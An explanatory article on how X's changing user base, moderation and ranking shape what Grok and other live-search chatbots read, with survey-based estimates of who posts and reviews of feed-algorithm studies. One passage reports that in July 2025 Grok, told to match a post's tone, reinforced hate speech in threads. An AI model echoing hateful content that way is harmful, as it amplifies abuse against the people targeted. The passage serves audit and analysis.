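# How a social platform's users shape the answers of chatbots that search it live

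## How a chatbot answers from a live social feed

A chatbot built on a large language model can answer from what the model learned in training, which ends at some date, or from what it looks up when the user asks. In the second method, usually called live retrieval, the system searches the web or a platform and gives the results to the model to read. Many assistants search web pages, and some also search a social platform, where the results are posts by members of the public.

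The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that searches X, formerly Twitter. People use it in a chat window or tag its account, @grok, in a post, and it replies publicly. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on it in the last week of August 2025. If someone asks Grok how people feel about a new tariff, the answer may rest on a few dozen posts. Those posts depend on who uses X, how much each user posts, what the moderators leave up and what the search ranks first.

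### From question to answer

xAI sells its search tool to outside developers, and the manual for that tool gives a detailed account of the sequence. xAI's *X Search*, updated on October 10, 2026, lists four functions that the model can call. Keyword search accepts X's advanced search operators and sorts the results by "Top" or "Latest". Semantic search matches meaning instead of exact words. User search finds accounts by name or description, and thread fetch brings back a single post together with the posts above it and the replies.

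The model chooses which of these to call and how often, and it writes the queries itself, so X's search receives the model's queries rather than the user's question. If a user asks how people reacted to a rocket launch, the model might search for the rocket's name, or for the name plus "explosion", and the two queries would probably return posts from rather different people.

The model reads the posts that X's search returns and can search again before it writes an answer with citations. It fetched few posts in xAI's sample requests. One request, limited to a single account over a single month, returned 19 posts. Another returned 44 posts and three user profiles after two searches. These totals count a post twice if two searches return it, so the model may have read fewer distinct posts.

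All this describes the developers' tool. For the consumer version of Grok, X says only that Grok can decide whether to search public posts and the web. The consumer version probably uses the same functions, but X does not say so. When Grok does not search, people posting today cannot influence its answer through live search, and an average over many questions will mix answers that used a search with answers that did not.

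A lopsided answer can originate in the corpus, in selection or in generation. The corpus is everything the search could return, in this case all posts visible on the platform at that moment, and it may already be lopsided. Selection depends on the model's queries and the platform's ranking, which together can draw a lopsided handful of posts from a balanced corpus. During generation, the model turns what it has read into an answer, and it can lean too heavily on some posts or ignore others. Better ranking cannot supply posts that nobody wrote. A new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's question) can change the queries and how the model uses the results, but it does not change the corpus.

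### Training, search and the thread

A post can reach a chatbot's answers through training as well as through live search. X may share public posts with xAI for training unless the user opts out, which users have been able to do since July 16, 2024, according to the Swiss data protection regulator, the FDPIC. Posts used in training shape the model's parameters, which then stay fixed until the developer trains or updates the model. A change in who uses X therefore affects answers through training only after a delay, and at the same time as any other changes in the new model.

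X's privacy settings treat training and live search separately. Users can opt out of having their posts used for training and fine-tuning, but Grok can still find those posts in a search unless they make their whole account private.

X also treats training and live search separately for outside companies. According to a June 2025 report carried by The Verge Today, X had barred developers from using its posts to train a "foundation or frontier model". But X lets all developers search the last seven days of posts, and lets paying customers search the full archive back to 2006. A chatbot that was never trained on X posts could therefore still read them live, if its developer paid for access and followed the rest of X's terms.

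The remaining way posts reach a bot is through the thread where a user tags it. When a user tags a bot under a post, the bot's input includes the conversation above the tag. People usually use @grok this way. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 prompts from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% were replies in existing threads. The person who tags the bot, rather than a search engine, chooses these posts, so the relevant users are those who ask, and they may differ from those who post. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites earlier work by Renault and colleagues in which users who asked Grok for fact-checks leaned Republican, while those who asked a rival bot from the search company Perplexity leaned Democratic.

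A thread can shape the tone of a chatbot's answer as well as its facts. In July 2025, instructions to match a post's tone led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in the thread, according to the @grok account's own explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

The routes overlap in practice. A single public reply can draw on old posts that xAI trained the model on, new posts found by search, and the thread above it. Mei and colleagues distinguish Grok from other leading models because it has X's data both in training and in use. The model can also pull in a thread on its own through thread fetch. If a developer restricts the search to certain accounts or dates, xAI applies those limits to keyword and semantic searches but not to thread fetches.

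### Which products do this

Grok has separate tools for searching X and the web, and xAI's current examples for both use the model Grok 4.7. The web tool can bring in content from other platforms. When Willison asked Grok for its search instructions in July 2025, the text he got included a suggestion to limit a query to the discussion site Reddit "when needed" (simonw, 2025, on the code-sharing site GitHub). The instructions may have changed since then.

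@grok still replies publicly, though Wack and Warren note that only paying subscribers now get these replies when demand is high. On October 8, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X's Grok bots get analytic search capabilities* that another product, an agent called Grok Bot, can now search and monitor X posts for any user. It can follow a breaking story or send a weekly roundup of an industry. The user sets such a task once, and the bot then searches X repeatedly, each time finding posts from a slightly different group of users.

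X's posts can also turn up in assistants other than Grok, and anyone auditing such an assistant would indirectly be auditing X's audience. Nous Research's *X (Twitter) Search* describes an agent that answers questions about X by passing them to xAI's tool and a Grok model, a process that can take one to two minutes for a complex query.

KOCPC's *Not just Grok!* (2025) described Perplexity's bot on X in March 2025 as working like @grok, and by June Dataconomy reported that any X user could summon it by tagging it in a post or a first-level comment. These reports establish that users can bring the bot into a thread, but not that it searches X for other posts. X has since tightened its rules for outside bots. It requires prior approval for AI-generated replies, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that from February 23 automated replies could go only to authors who had mentioned the replying account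 or quoted its post. A bot that waits for a tag fits within those limits, but it is unconfirmed whether Perplexity's bot still answers in December 2026.

Reddit, the other platform whose posts commonly come up in this connection, has a deal with Google that The Verge Today mentions as an example of an AI training deal. A training deal is not evidence of live retrieval, and the terms may have changed since. A Reddit post in a chatbot's answer also doesn't imply that the chatbot's company has a licence. Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in June 2025 over alleged crawling of its site, and UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, lists Reddit among the organisations that sued Perplexity that year in cases alleging unauthorised scraping, among other things.

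A chatbot can find forum posts through general web search, without any special arrangement for a social platform. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a model that searches the internet, refines its searches as it reads and cites its sources. If a Reddit page ranks well for the query, the model may read it. The page reflects Reddit's audience, but it was selected by a web index rather than Reddit's own search, so findings about how X ranks posts will not apply.

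### Why the audience is a hidden input

A developer who builds on Grok can specify the model in each request and keep the prompt fixed, but has no comparable setting for the audience. If many supporters of one party leave X after an election, or stay but stop posting, the same question to the same model will bring back different posts, and the answer may change. This can happen without any change to the model version or prompt, and users get no notice that different people are posting. Audience drift here means a change over time in who uses the platform or who posts on it.

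xAI's tool can restrict a search to posts from a given period, such as September, which excludes later posts, but posts from that period continue to disappear. Wack and Warren collected 39,186 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026, and by August their authors or X had deleted, hidden or removed 11.5% of them. These posts are not typical, so the rate for ordinary posts could well be different. Still, searches of the same period run six months apart would cover different sets of posts.

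Outsiders also cannot easily rule out the other explanations. xAI, now listed on GitHub as SpaceXAI, publishes prompts there for Grok and the @grok bot, but as of September 2026 the collection had last been updated on November 18, 2025, so it is poor evidence that the prompt stayed the same. X also shares users' activity with xAI to personalise Grok unless they opt out, so two people may get different answers for reasons unrelated to who else is posting.

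### The chain as a formula

The path from posters to reading matter is a multiplication. Divide the people who post on a topic into groups. For each group $g$, let $w_g$ be its share of all the posts on that topic, $v_g$ the fraction of its posts that stay visible, and $r_g$ the chance that the search retrieves one of its visible posts. The group's share of what the model reads, $s_g$, is

$$s_g = \frac{w_g\, v_g\, r_g}{\sum_h w_h\, v_h\, r_h}$$

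where the sum in the denominator runs over all groups $h$. The first two factors describe the corpus and the last describes selection.

In the formula, $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of posts, so each user counts in proportion to how much they post. This post-weighted composition differs from audience composition, which is each group's share of the platform's users and counts someone who never posts the same as someone who posts fifty times a day.

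All the numbers in this example are invented. Two groups write 100,000 posts, with 60% from group A and 40% from group B. Moderation leaves 95% of A's posts and 90% of B's visible. Over a large batch of questions, the search retrieves 2% of A's visible posts and 1% of B's.

| | Posts | Still visible | Retrieved | Share of what the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60,000 | 57,000 | 1,140 | 76% |
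| Group B | 40,000 | 36,000 | 360 | 24% |

In this made-up case, group A writes 60% of the posts but accounts for 76% of what the model reads. A's advantage over the other group is 1.5 to 1 in posts, about 1.06 to 1 in visibility and 2 to 1 in retrieval, which multiply to about 3.17 to 1, or 76%. Only these ratios matter, so halving both groups' retrieval rates would not change the result. Equal visibility would lower A's share only to 75%, while equal retrieval would lower it to 61%, so an auditor here would do better to examine the search before the moderation.

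The same arithmetic gives a first estimate of the effect of drift. If A's share of posts falls from 60% to 50% and nothing else changes, its share of the posts the model reads falls from 76% to 68%. But if the search favours posts with many likes, and A's departing members were the ones who liked A's posts, A's retrieval rate will also fall and the true drop will be larger. Retrieval rates also apply only to a particular topic and set of queries, and the model may word its queries differently next month.

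The formula measures shares of what the model reads before it generates an answer, so it does not measure how much each post affects that answer. The model may discount thirty angry posts and follow one from a statistics office. The formula also leaves out posts that the model reads because somebody tagged the bot beneath them.

Group A's share of the posts will vary widely around 76% from one answer to the next. With 19 posts, the number in xAI's sample request, we would expect about 14 from group A, but anything from 11 to 18 would be unremarkable if each post were an independent draw. Real counts will vary more than that, because one thread fetch can bring in a whole conversation among people who agree with each other.

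## Measuring who writes the posts

To use the formula from the previous section, an auditor needs $w_g$, group $g$'s share of the posts on a topic. Pollsters publish how many people in each group use the platform, but they rarely publish this share.

### From users to posts

A survey can still yield $w_g$ if it asks people how much they post. Suppose respondent $i$ stands for $a_i$ people in the population (the survey weight) and writes $p_i$ posts a month. Then

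$$w_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} a_i\, p_i}{\sum_i a_i\, p_i}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all respondents. Setting every $p_i$ to 1 gives audience composition instead. With real posting counts, someone who never posts has $p_i = 0$ and drops out.

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 users. Half are light posters, who each write 5 posts a month, and half are heavy posters, who each write 100.

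| | Users | Never post | Light posters | Heavy posters | Posts a month | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 2,400 | 75% |
| Group B | 500 | 416 | 80 | 4 | 800 | 25% |

A poll would show this platform's users evenly split between groups A and B, but group A writes three times as many posts. Group A has sixteen more heavy posters than group B, and they account for the whole gap of 1,600 posts. If ten of A's heavy posters stopped writing but kept reading, the poll result would not change, but A's share of posts would fall from 75% to 64%.

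The result also depends on how the survey records heavy posting, because the heaviest posters affect the result most and a multiple-choice question measures their posting least accurately. If the top answer is "daily or more" and the analyst counts that as 30 posts a month, A's share comes out at 66% instead of 75%.

### How the posters on X changed sides

The most useful survey for this purpose is the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic series on US voters that goes back to 1948. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) compares the 2020 and 2024 rounds, conducted before and after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. ANES asked about social media in its post-election interviews, which reached 7,449 people in 2020 and 4,964 in 2024. Törnberg used weights that make these respondents resemble adult US citizens.

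He measured party by presidential vote and reported the Democratic share minus the Republican share, in percentage points. This measure leaves out people who post but didn't vote.

Törnberg calculated this balance for users, visits and posts. Everyone who had visited the platform counted once as a user. For visits, he multiplied each person's survey weight by a score for how often they visited: 35 for the most frequent visitors, then 21, 7, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. For posts, he used scores of 20, 10, 5, 2 and 0. He calls the visit scores approximate monthly counts, although 7 for someone who visits about once a day looks more like a weekly count. This doesn't affect the result, because only the ratios between scores matter.

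In 2020 Democratic voters outnumbered Republican voters among Twitter's users and accounted for more of the visits and posts, with a lead of about 56 points in posts. By 2024 the users still leaned slightly Democratic, but the Democratic lead in visits had shrunk considerably and a modest majority of posts came from Republicans. Törnberg puts the swing among posts at about 73 points, which implies a Republican lead of roughly 17.

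Leaving aside votes for other candidates, those figures mean that the Democratic share of posts fell from about 78% to about 42%. If moderation and search treated both sides alike, about sixteen of every twenty political posts by US voters that a chatbot read would have come from Democrats at first, and about eight later. Someone who tracked only the user base would have seen a slight Democratic lean in 2024 and expected few problems.

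Democrats mostly kept visiting X but posted far less. In early 2025, 40% of Democratic users described their recent experiences on the site as mostly negative, against 11% of Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site's politics*. Total posting fell by nearly half, dropping sharply among Democratic voters and non-voters but staying comparatively stable among Republican voters. A corpus can therefore become much more Republican without a surge in Republican posts. If Republican volume had stayed level, Democratic volume would have had to fall by about 80% to produce Törnberg's swing.

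Posting on Facebook also fell by nearly half over the same four years, but its partisan balance moved only modestly toward Republicans. A fall in volume alone is weak evidence that the composition of posts has changed. Posting on X became slightly more evenly spread, so the survey provides no evidence that a shrinking group of very active people took over the platform.

Posters differ from everyone else in more than party. Törnberg also looked at affective polarization, the gap between how warmly a person rates the two parties on a scale from 0 to 100. On both platforms, people with larger gaps posted more about politics, and people with mixed or moderate feelings posted least. In 2020 the most active posters on Twitter were Democrats with strong feelings about the parties, and by 2024 they were Republicans with strong feelings. A set of retrieved posts with equal numbers of posts from Democrats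 and Republicans would therefore still over-represent people who dislike the other side.

### How firm the numbers are

In the October 2025 preprint of the same paper, Törnberg (2025) reported noticeably smaller figures, with a Democratic lead of about 45 points among 2020 posts and a swing of about 50.

| Version | Democratic lead in 2020 | Swing by 2024 | Implied Republican lead in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
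| Preprint, October 2025 | 45 points | about 50 points | about 5 points |
| Journal, 2026 | 56 points | about 73 points | about 17 points |

Both versions report the same samples and the same conversion scores, and neither explains why their results differ. The code is public, so someone could trace the cause. Until then, the direction of the shift looks solid, but its size is uncertain. The journal version implies that the number of Democratic posts per Republican post fell to a fifth of its 2020 level, while the preprint implies a fall to about a third. Anyone using these figures to model what a chatbot reads should run the model with both.

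The scores are also calculated as if the survey answers were numbers of posts, but the answers describe a proportion of the occasions on which someone uses the site. Törnberg describes the answers as running from "multiple times per day" to "never", but the codebook for the 2020 survey (ANES 2022) lists different ones. The survey asked respondents who had visited Twitter in the past year how often they posted about political issues or candidates "when using Twitter", and they could answer always, most of the time, about half of the time, sometimes or never.

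A woman who opens Twitter once or twice a month and posts about politics every time scores 20. A man who visits many times a day and sometimes posts about politics scores 2, although he very likely writes more political posts than she does. A better estimate would multiply the share of visits on which someone posts about politics by the number of visits. If we use Törnberg's visit scores and count "sometimes" as a quarter of visits, the man scores 8.75 and the woman 0.5.

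This correction could make the swing larger or smaller, but probably wouldn't reverse it, because the balance of visits also moved toward Republicans. The 2024 questionnaire may also have been worded differently, which an auditor should check before comparing the two years.

The ANES question covers only political posts, which suits an audit of a chatbot's answers about tariffs or elections. People who post about politics are the wrong group to count when the answers are about a rocket launch or a football match, and ANES has no equivalent question for those topics.

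Sampling error is larger than the size of the survey suggests. About a fifth of US adults used X in 2024, so the 4,964 people in the second interview probably included around 1,000 X users, and only some of those posted about politics. Unequal scores then shrink the useful sample further. The standard measure of this loss is Kish's effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

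$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i p_i\right)^2}{\sum_i (a_i p_i)^2}$$

If 200 political posters had equal survey weights, and 20 of them scored 20 while the other 180 scored 2, their effective sample size would be only about 66. The margin of error on a party's lead would be about 24 points either way. With a sample like that in each year, a 73-point swing would still be clear, but a 17-point Republican lead could easily be chance. Törnberg applied Kish's correction to his confidence intervals, but in the text he gives no interval for the 56 or the 73.

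People also misreport how much they post. *How Accurate Are Survey Responses on Social Media and Politics?* compared survey answers from the 2016 US election campaign with the same respondents' actual Twitter and Facebook activity, using a trained classifier to identify posts about politics. Self-reports tended to correlate with actual activity on average, but the discrepancies for individuals were often worrying, and extreme outliers were a particular problem. The study recommends answer options that cover a wider range at the top end and a clear definition of a post "about politics", both of which the ANES question on Twitter lacks.

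### Newer figures on users

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks every year who uses which platform. Its figures are more recent than those from ANES, but they count users rather than posts. Gottfried and Park (2025) reported in *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* that 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats used X, counting independents with the party they lean toward. Two years earlier, the shares were 20% and 26%.

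The newest survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), was published on October 19 and covers 5,511 adults surveyed between January 30 and June 18. It found that 18% of adults used X, down from 21%. X was used by 20% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats, a difference well within sampling error, so the Republican lead among users in 2025 has more or less disappeared.

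These percentages are rates of use within each party, not each party's share of the users. If the two parties are about the same size, Democrats made up 26 of every 46 partisan users in 2023, or 57%, then 44% in 2025 and 49% in 2026. The user base has shifted back and forth by a few points around an even split, while Törnberg's post-weighted balance moved from a large Democratic lead to a Republican one.

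Pew's numbers differ slightly from Törnberg's even for users. Pew asks all adults whether they ever use X and sorts them by the party they identify with or lean toward. ANES asks citizens whether they visited X in the past year, and Törnberg sorts them by how they voted. Any of these choices could produce a gap of a few points between the two sources.

The rates below are the latest by party for other platforms. The Bluesky split comes from Pew's 2025 survey, as reported in techyes' *Pew social media landscape 2025*.

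| Platform | All adults, 2025 | All adults, 2026 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 21% | 18% | 20% (2026) | 19% (2026) |
| Reddit | 26% | 25% | 20% (2026) | 32% (2026) |
| Threads | 8% | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Bluesky | 4% | no figure | 1% (2025) | 8% (2025) |
| Truth Social | 3% | 4% | 7% (2026) | 1% (2026) |

Gottfried and Park say only that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use Threads. Truth Social's and Bluesky's users each lean so heavily toward one party that weighting them by how much they post could hardly make them balanced. Democrats would be about 62% of Reddit's partisan users if the parties were equal in size, and Reddit's posts could plausibly lean either more or less toward Democrats than its users do.

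How often people use X doesn't show who writes the posts, because someone who reads it every day but never posts adds nothing to what a chatbot can find. In a separate Pew survey from early 2025, 12% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats used X daily, according to Gottfried and Park. That makes Republicans about 57% of daily partisan users, almost the same as their 56% of all partisan users that year.

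ANES data could fill part of this gap for Reddit. The 2020 codebook lists the same questions for Reddit as for Facebook and Twitter/X, covering how often people use the platform and how often they post about politics there, although Törnberg writes that data on posting and frequency exist only for the other two. An analyst could already calculate a post-weighted balance for Reddit in 2020. A comparison with 2024 depends on whether ANES repeated the questions that year.

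Use of X also differs by age and sex. In 2026, 31% of adults under 30 used X, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over, and 23% of men used it, compared with 14% of women. The difference between men and women was proportionally larger for daily use, at 15% of men and 6% of women in 2025. If posting is more unequal still, as it was for party, a chatbot that searches X for "what people think" will mostly be reading posts by men, though no survey here measures this directly.

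### People and accounts outside the surveys

ANES samples US citizens aged 18 and over who live in households. It excludes people in prisons or long-term care, active-duty military abroad and people without a fixed address. Törnberg adds that it under-represents people without reliable internet access and people who speak neither English nor Spanish. Pew includes non-citizens who live in the United States. Neither survey covers anyone under 18 or anyone living abroad, but a search on X can return posts from any country, including Japan, where X has a very different audience.

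Many people also decline to take part. The response rate was about 37% for the new part of the 2020 ANES sample and 29% for Pew's 2025 survey. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education. But among people of the same age and education, those who agree to a long interview about an election may well be more interested in politics than those who refuse, and so more likely to post about it.

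Very prolific posters are hard to catch in any sample. If one adult in 10,000 wrote hundreds of posts a day, a survey of 5,000 people would probably include none of them, yet a search might return their posts constantly. Surveys that ask people how they vote also leave out the accounts of newspapers, companies, campaigns and government offices, which post heavily.

Automated and foreign-run accounts also belong in $w_g$, because a search can retrieve their posts too. Some are openly automated, such as @grok, which posts enormous numbers of replies. Others pose as ordinary voters, and how an auditor should count their posts depends on the aim. An account abroad that poses as a Republican in Ohio belongs with the Republicans if the aim is to explain a chatbot's answer, because the model treats its posts as Republican, but it should be left out if the aim is to judge whether the answer reflects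 American opinion. It is best to record what each account appears to be and what is known about it in separate columns.

Platform data can help fill the second column. Since November 2025, X has shown on profiles the country or region where it believes an account is based. An auditor can look this up for the author of each post a chatbot retrieves and compare it with where the author claims to live. A mismatch is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove deception, since people emigrate, travel and use virtual private networks that disguise their location. Users can also choose to display only a region, and a location doesn't show whether a person or a program is writing.

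Nobody outside X can count all such accounts reliably, but it is possible to work out how much they could matter. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the posts on a topic comes from accounts that surveys don't reach. If the survey puts a group's share at $w$, its true share lies somewhere between

$$(1-f)\,w \quad \text{and} \quad (1-f)\,w + f$$

depending on whether none or all of the missing accounts post as members of that group. Törnberg's 2024 figures put Democrats at about 42% of posts. If a fifth of political posts came from unsurveyed accounts (an invented figure), the share of posts that read as Democratic could be anywhere from 33% to 53%. That range is wider than the difference between the preprint and the journal version, so for the present-day level, as opposed to the swing, the missing accounts may be the bigger worry.

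### Inferring who the authors are

Surveys describe the whole platform, but an auditor also needs to know who wrote the forty posts that a chatbot read. The usual method is to guess each author's traits from their name, self-description, earlier posts and the accounts they follow.

Language models with web access can now estimate who writes posts with little effort. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on 48 made-up X accounts and on 1,384 survey participants from several countries whose real traits were known. Given only usernames, the models could open the profiles and predict the users' demographics with reasonable accuracy. The made-up accounts also revealed gender and political biases in how the models judged accounts with little activity.

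That weakness matters less when users are weighted by how much they post than when each user counts once, because quiet accounts write few of the posts. It matters more if the search ranks posts by popularity, because a single post from a nearly empty account can go viral and appear in the chatbot's search results.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can invent a lopsided audience when its mistakes favour one side. Let $t$ be the chance that it correctly labels an author from group A, and $u$ the chance that it correctly labels one from group B. If A's true share is $w$, the share that the classifier reports is

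$$\hat{w} = t\,w + (1-u)(1-w)$$

Take a perfectly balanced set of authors, with $t = 0.9$ and $u = 0.7$. The classifier is right 80% of the time and reports that 60% of the authors belong to group A. Solving the equation for $w$ undoes the damage:

$$w = \frac{\hat{w} - (1-u)}{t + u - 1}$$

With the same numbers, this gives $0.3 / 0.6$, or 50%. The correction works only if $t$ and $u$ are measured on authors who are like those in the audit and whose traits are known from another source. Error rates measured on American accounts that post often won't hold for accounts that post rarely or in Japanese. To estimate shares of posts, the auditor should also weight the test accounts by how much they post.

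Guessing an author's party from the text of the retrieved posts can confuse party with opinion. A Democrat who attacks a Democratic president may well be classified as a Republican. The opinion in the post is worth knowing, but an auditor who treats it as the author's party can't tell whether different people are posting or the same people have changed their minds. It is safer to infer party from the author's older posts or the accounts they follow, and to record the opinion in the retrieved post separately.

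Inferring people's politics from their posts raises privacy concerns. Someone who posts about football hasn't agreed to have a stranger record a guess at their politics, and that guess can do harm whether it is right or wrong. EU data protection law gives special protection to information that reveals political opinions. Alizadeh and colleagues warn that this kind of inference could also serve information operations and targeted advertising. They recommend that developers restrict it in public products while keeping controlled access for verified researchers.

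Auditors need only the shares of groups, so they can discard each account's label after adding up the totals and leave out groups so small that readers could identify their members. They can also survey users and link the answers to their accounts, as the 2016 study of survey accuracy did, to get known traits and real post counts for the same people. Few people will agree to this, and those who do may not resemble the rest, but even a few hundred volunteers would supply the error rates needed for the correction.

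## Measuring what moderation and ranking do to the posts

When X changes a rule or a ranking, the direct effect is that the company removes, labels, hides or promotes posts. The indirect effect is that some people leave, some join and some stop posting. These effects need different remedies, because X could make hidden posts visible again within a day, but people who left because of a rule may not return when the company drops it.

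The direct effect mostly changes visibility, $v$, and retrieval, $r$, in the formula for what a model reads, while the indirect effect changes the posts people write, $w$. Suspensions and reinstatements are an exception because they are company decisions that determine who can write at all.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B write equally many posts, moderators treat them alike, and the search favours A by 1.2 to 1, so A supplies 55% of what the model reads. A new rule then hides more of B's posts, giving A a visibility advantage of 1.1 to 1. This alone would raise A's share only to 57%. But some of B's members quit in protest, and B writes a third fewer posts, which brings A's share to 66%. An auditor who looked only at hidden posts would miss most of the change.

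### What X has changed since October 2022

- October 27, 2022: Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter. Most of the staff then left, including many people in trust and safety, and the company disbanded its advisory council on moderation, according to Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk’s leadership*. Musk also welcomed far-right figures back to the platform, as Iyer (2024) notes in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*.
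- December 15, 2022: Twitter suspended ten journalists after changing its policy on doxxing, which means publishing private information such as where someone is.
- March 2023: Twitter published its ranking code, which made the system open to public audit, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).
- September 2023: X began limiting the visibility of whole accounts, where it had previously limited only posts. Fortune (2023) quoted a notice warning users that X might exclude their accounts from timelines, trends and search results.
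- By the end of 2024: X had extended its "restricted reach" labels, at first only for hateful conduct, to abuse and harassment, civic integrity and violent content. X's *California Terms of Service Report* lists exclusion from search among the things a label can do.
- November 2025: X began showing on profiles where it believes accounts are based.
- February 2026: X restricted automated replies.
- July 2026: X changed how its feed uses predicted replies, according to its former head of product, Nikita Bier, whom 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes.

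The list can't be complete, because X can change its ranking without telling anyone. If an auditor finds a jump in the data on a date with no announcement, the company may still have changed something that day.

### Hate speech before and after the purchase

Hickey and colleagues measured English-language hate speech from the start of 2022 to June 9, 2023. They collected posts containing terms from a fixed list, from randomly chosen five-minute windows, and scored them with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how toxic a text is. They kept posts with a toxicity score of at least 0.7 and dropped the sexually explicit ones. They read 100 posts from before this filtering and found that 44 were clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 posts from after it. As a baseline for ordinary activity, they collected posts containing the common words "thing", "any" or "tell".

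| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| With a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| With a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| With a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Baseline posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hate posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |

Relative to ordinary posts, hate posts became about 38% more common. The rise in likes is harder to judge because the paper gives the increase for baseline posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly averages imply 32%.

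The increase can't simply be attributed to Musk's policies. It began just before he took over, possibly because users expected looser rules, and the biggest spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender woman. Without the worst week, the increase was still 44%, so that controversy doesn't account for it. A count of posts also depends on both what people write and what moderators leave up. If users write 1,000 more hateful posts and moderators remove 1,000 more, the count stays the same, and only the company has full records of the removals.

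The effect on a chatbot depends heavily on the question. There was roughly one post that met the study's strict definition for every 5,700 baseline posts, so a search about tariffs would seldom return any. A search about transgender people would be much more likely to return them, and transphobic slurs increased the most.

Hickey and colleagues also checked for bots with a tool that scores how automated an account looks. Among 100 randomly chosen accounts from each period, scores rose significantly after the purchase. When they instead sampled 100 random posts and scored the accounts that posted them, which gives busy accounts more weight, they found no significant increase. The second comparison is more useful here because a chatbot reads posts, although samples of 100 could easily miss a moderate change.

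### What X's feed promotes

The strongest evidence on X's feed comes from a randomized experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic feed, "For you", or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting, for a total of 268,532 posts from each feed.

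| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The algorithm favoured conservative posts, but liberal posts still outnumbered them by almost two to one in this sample. After adjusting for differences between users, Gauthier and colleagues estimated that conservative content was 19.9% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal content 3.1% more common. A search that favoured posts in the same proportions would return about 54% conservative posts from an evenly split corpus. That shift is small compared with the swing of roughly 73 points that Törnberg found in who posts. The loss of news organizations is much larger,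 and a search with the same preference would leave a model with far fewer news reports to check other posts against.

The feed also changed people's views and habits. Among users who had previously chosen the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users who had previously chosen it. One likely reason is that they had started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and kept following them after it was switched off. Differences between the people who chose each feed may also have contributed. Party identification and hostility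 between the parties didn't change.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 active US users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire covering 19 personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and a browser extension collected their "For you" and "Following" feeds. The researchers scored the posts on the same values. Posts from accounts that participants followed tended to match their values, but the posts the algorithm was most likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values.

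Replies appear to explain this. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, an article by members of the research team in Fast Company Middle East, reports that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Epstein told 404 Media that there might be more right-wing content on X overall, or that Democrats might engage more with posts they dislike. The study was observational, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

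The 2024 result also describes the feed as it was that year. Bier confirmed that X had once favoured replies. He said that in July 2026 it boosted predicted replies to friends' posts 15-fold, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data that outsiders could use to check this. If he is right, an auditor who reused the 2024 result would overestimate the anger in today's feed.

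Other audits agree on the general direction. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39.2% more toxic content and 32.3% more polarizing content in "For you" than in "Following". Left-leaning users got over 22% more right-leaning content in "For you" than in "Following", while right-leaning users got 17% less left-leaning content. However, *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) describes X's "Following" feed as algorithmically ranked too, though it favours recent posts. Recent audits may therefore be comparing two rankings, and the difference between them could be smaller than the full effect of either.

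The German study also compared how often 436 politicians from eight parties appeared in the default feed with how often they posted, a baseline closer to the one a chatbot auditor needs. It found that parties at the political extremes were overrepresented. Engagement probably explains part of this, since the far-right AfD and the far-left BSW may attract more likes, but other factors connected with party, which the study couldn't identify, also contributed.

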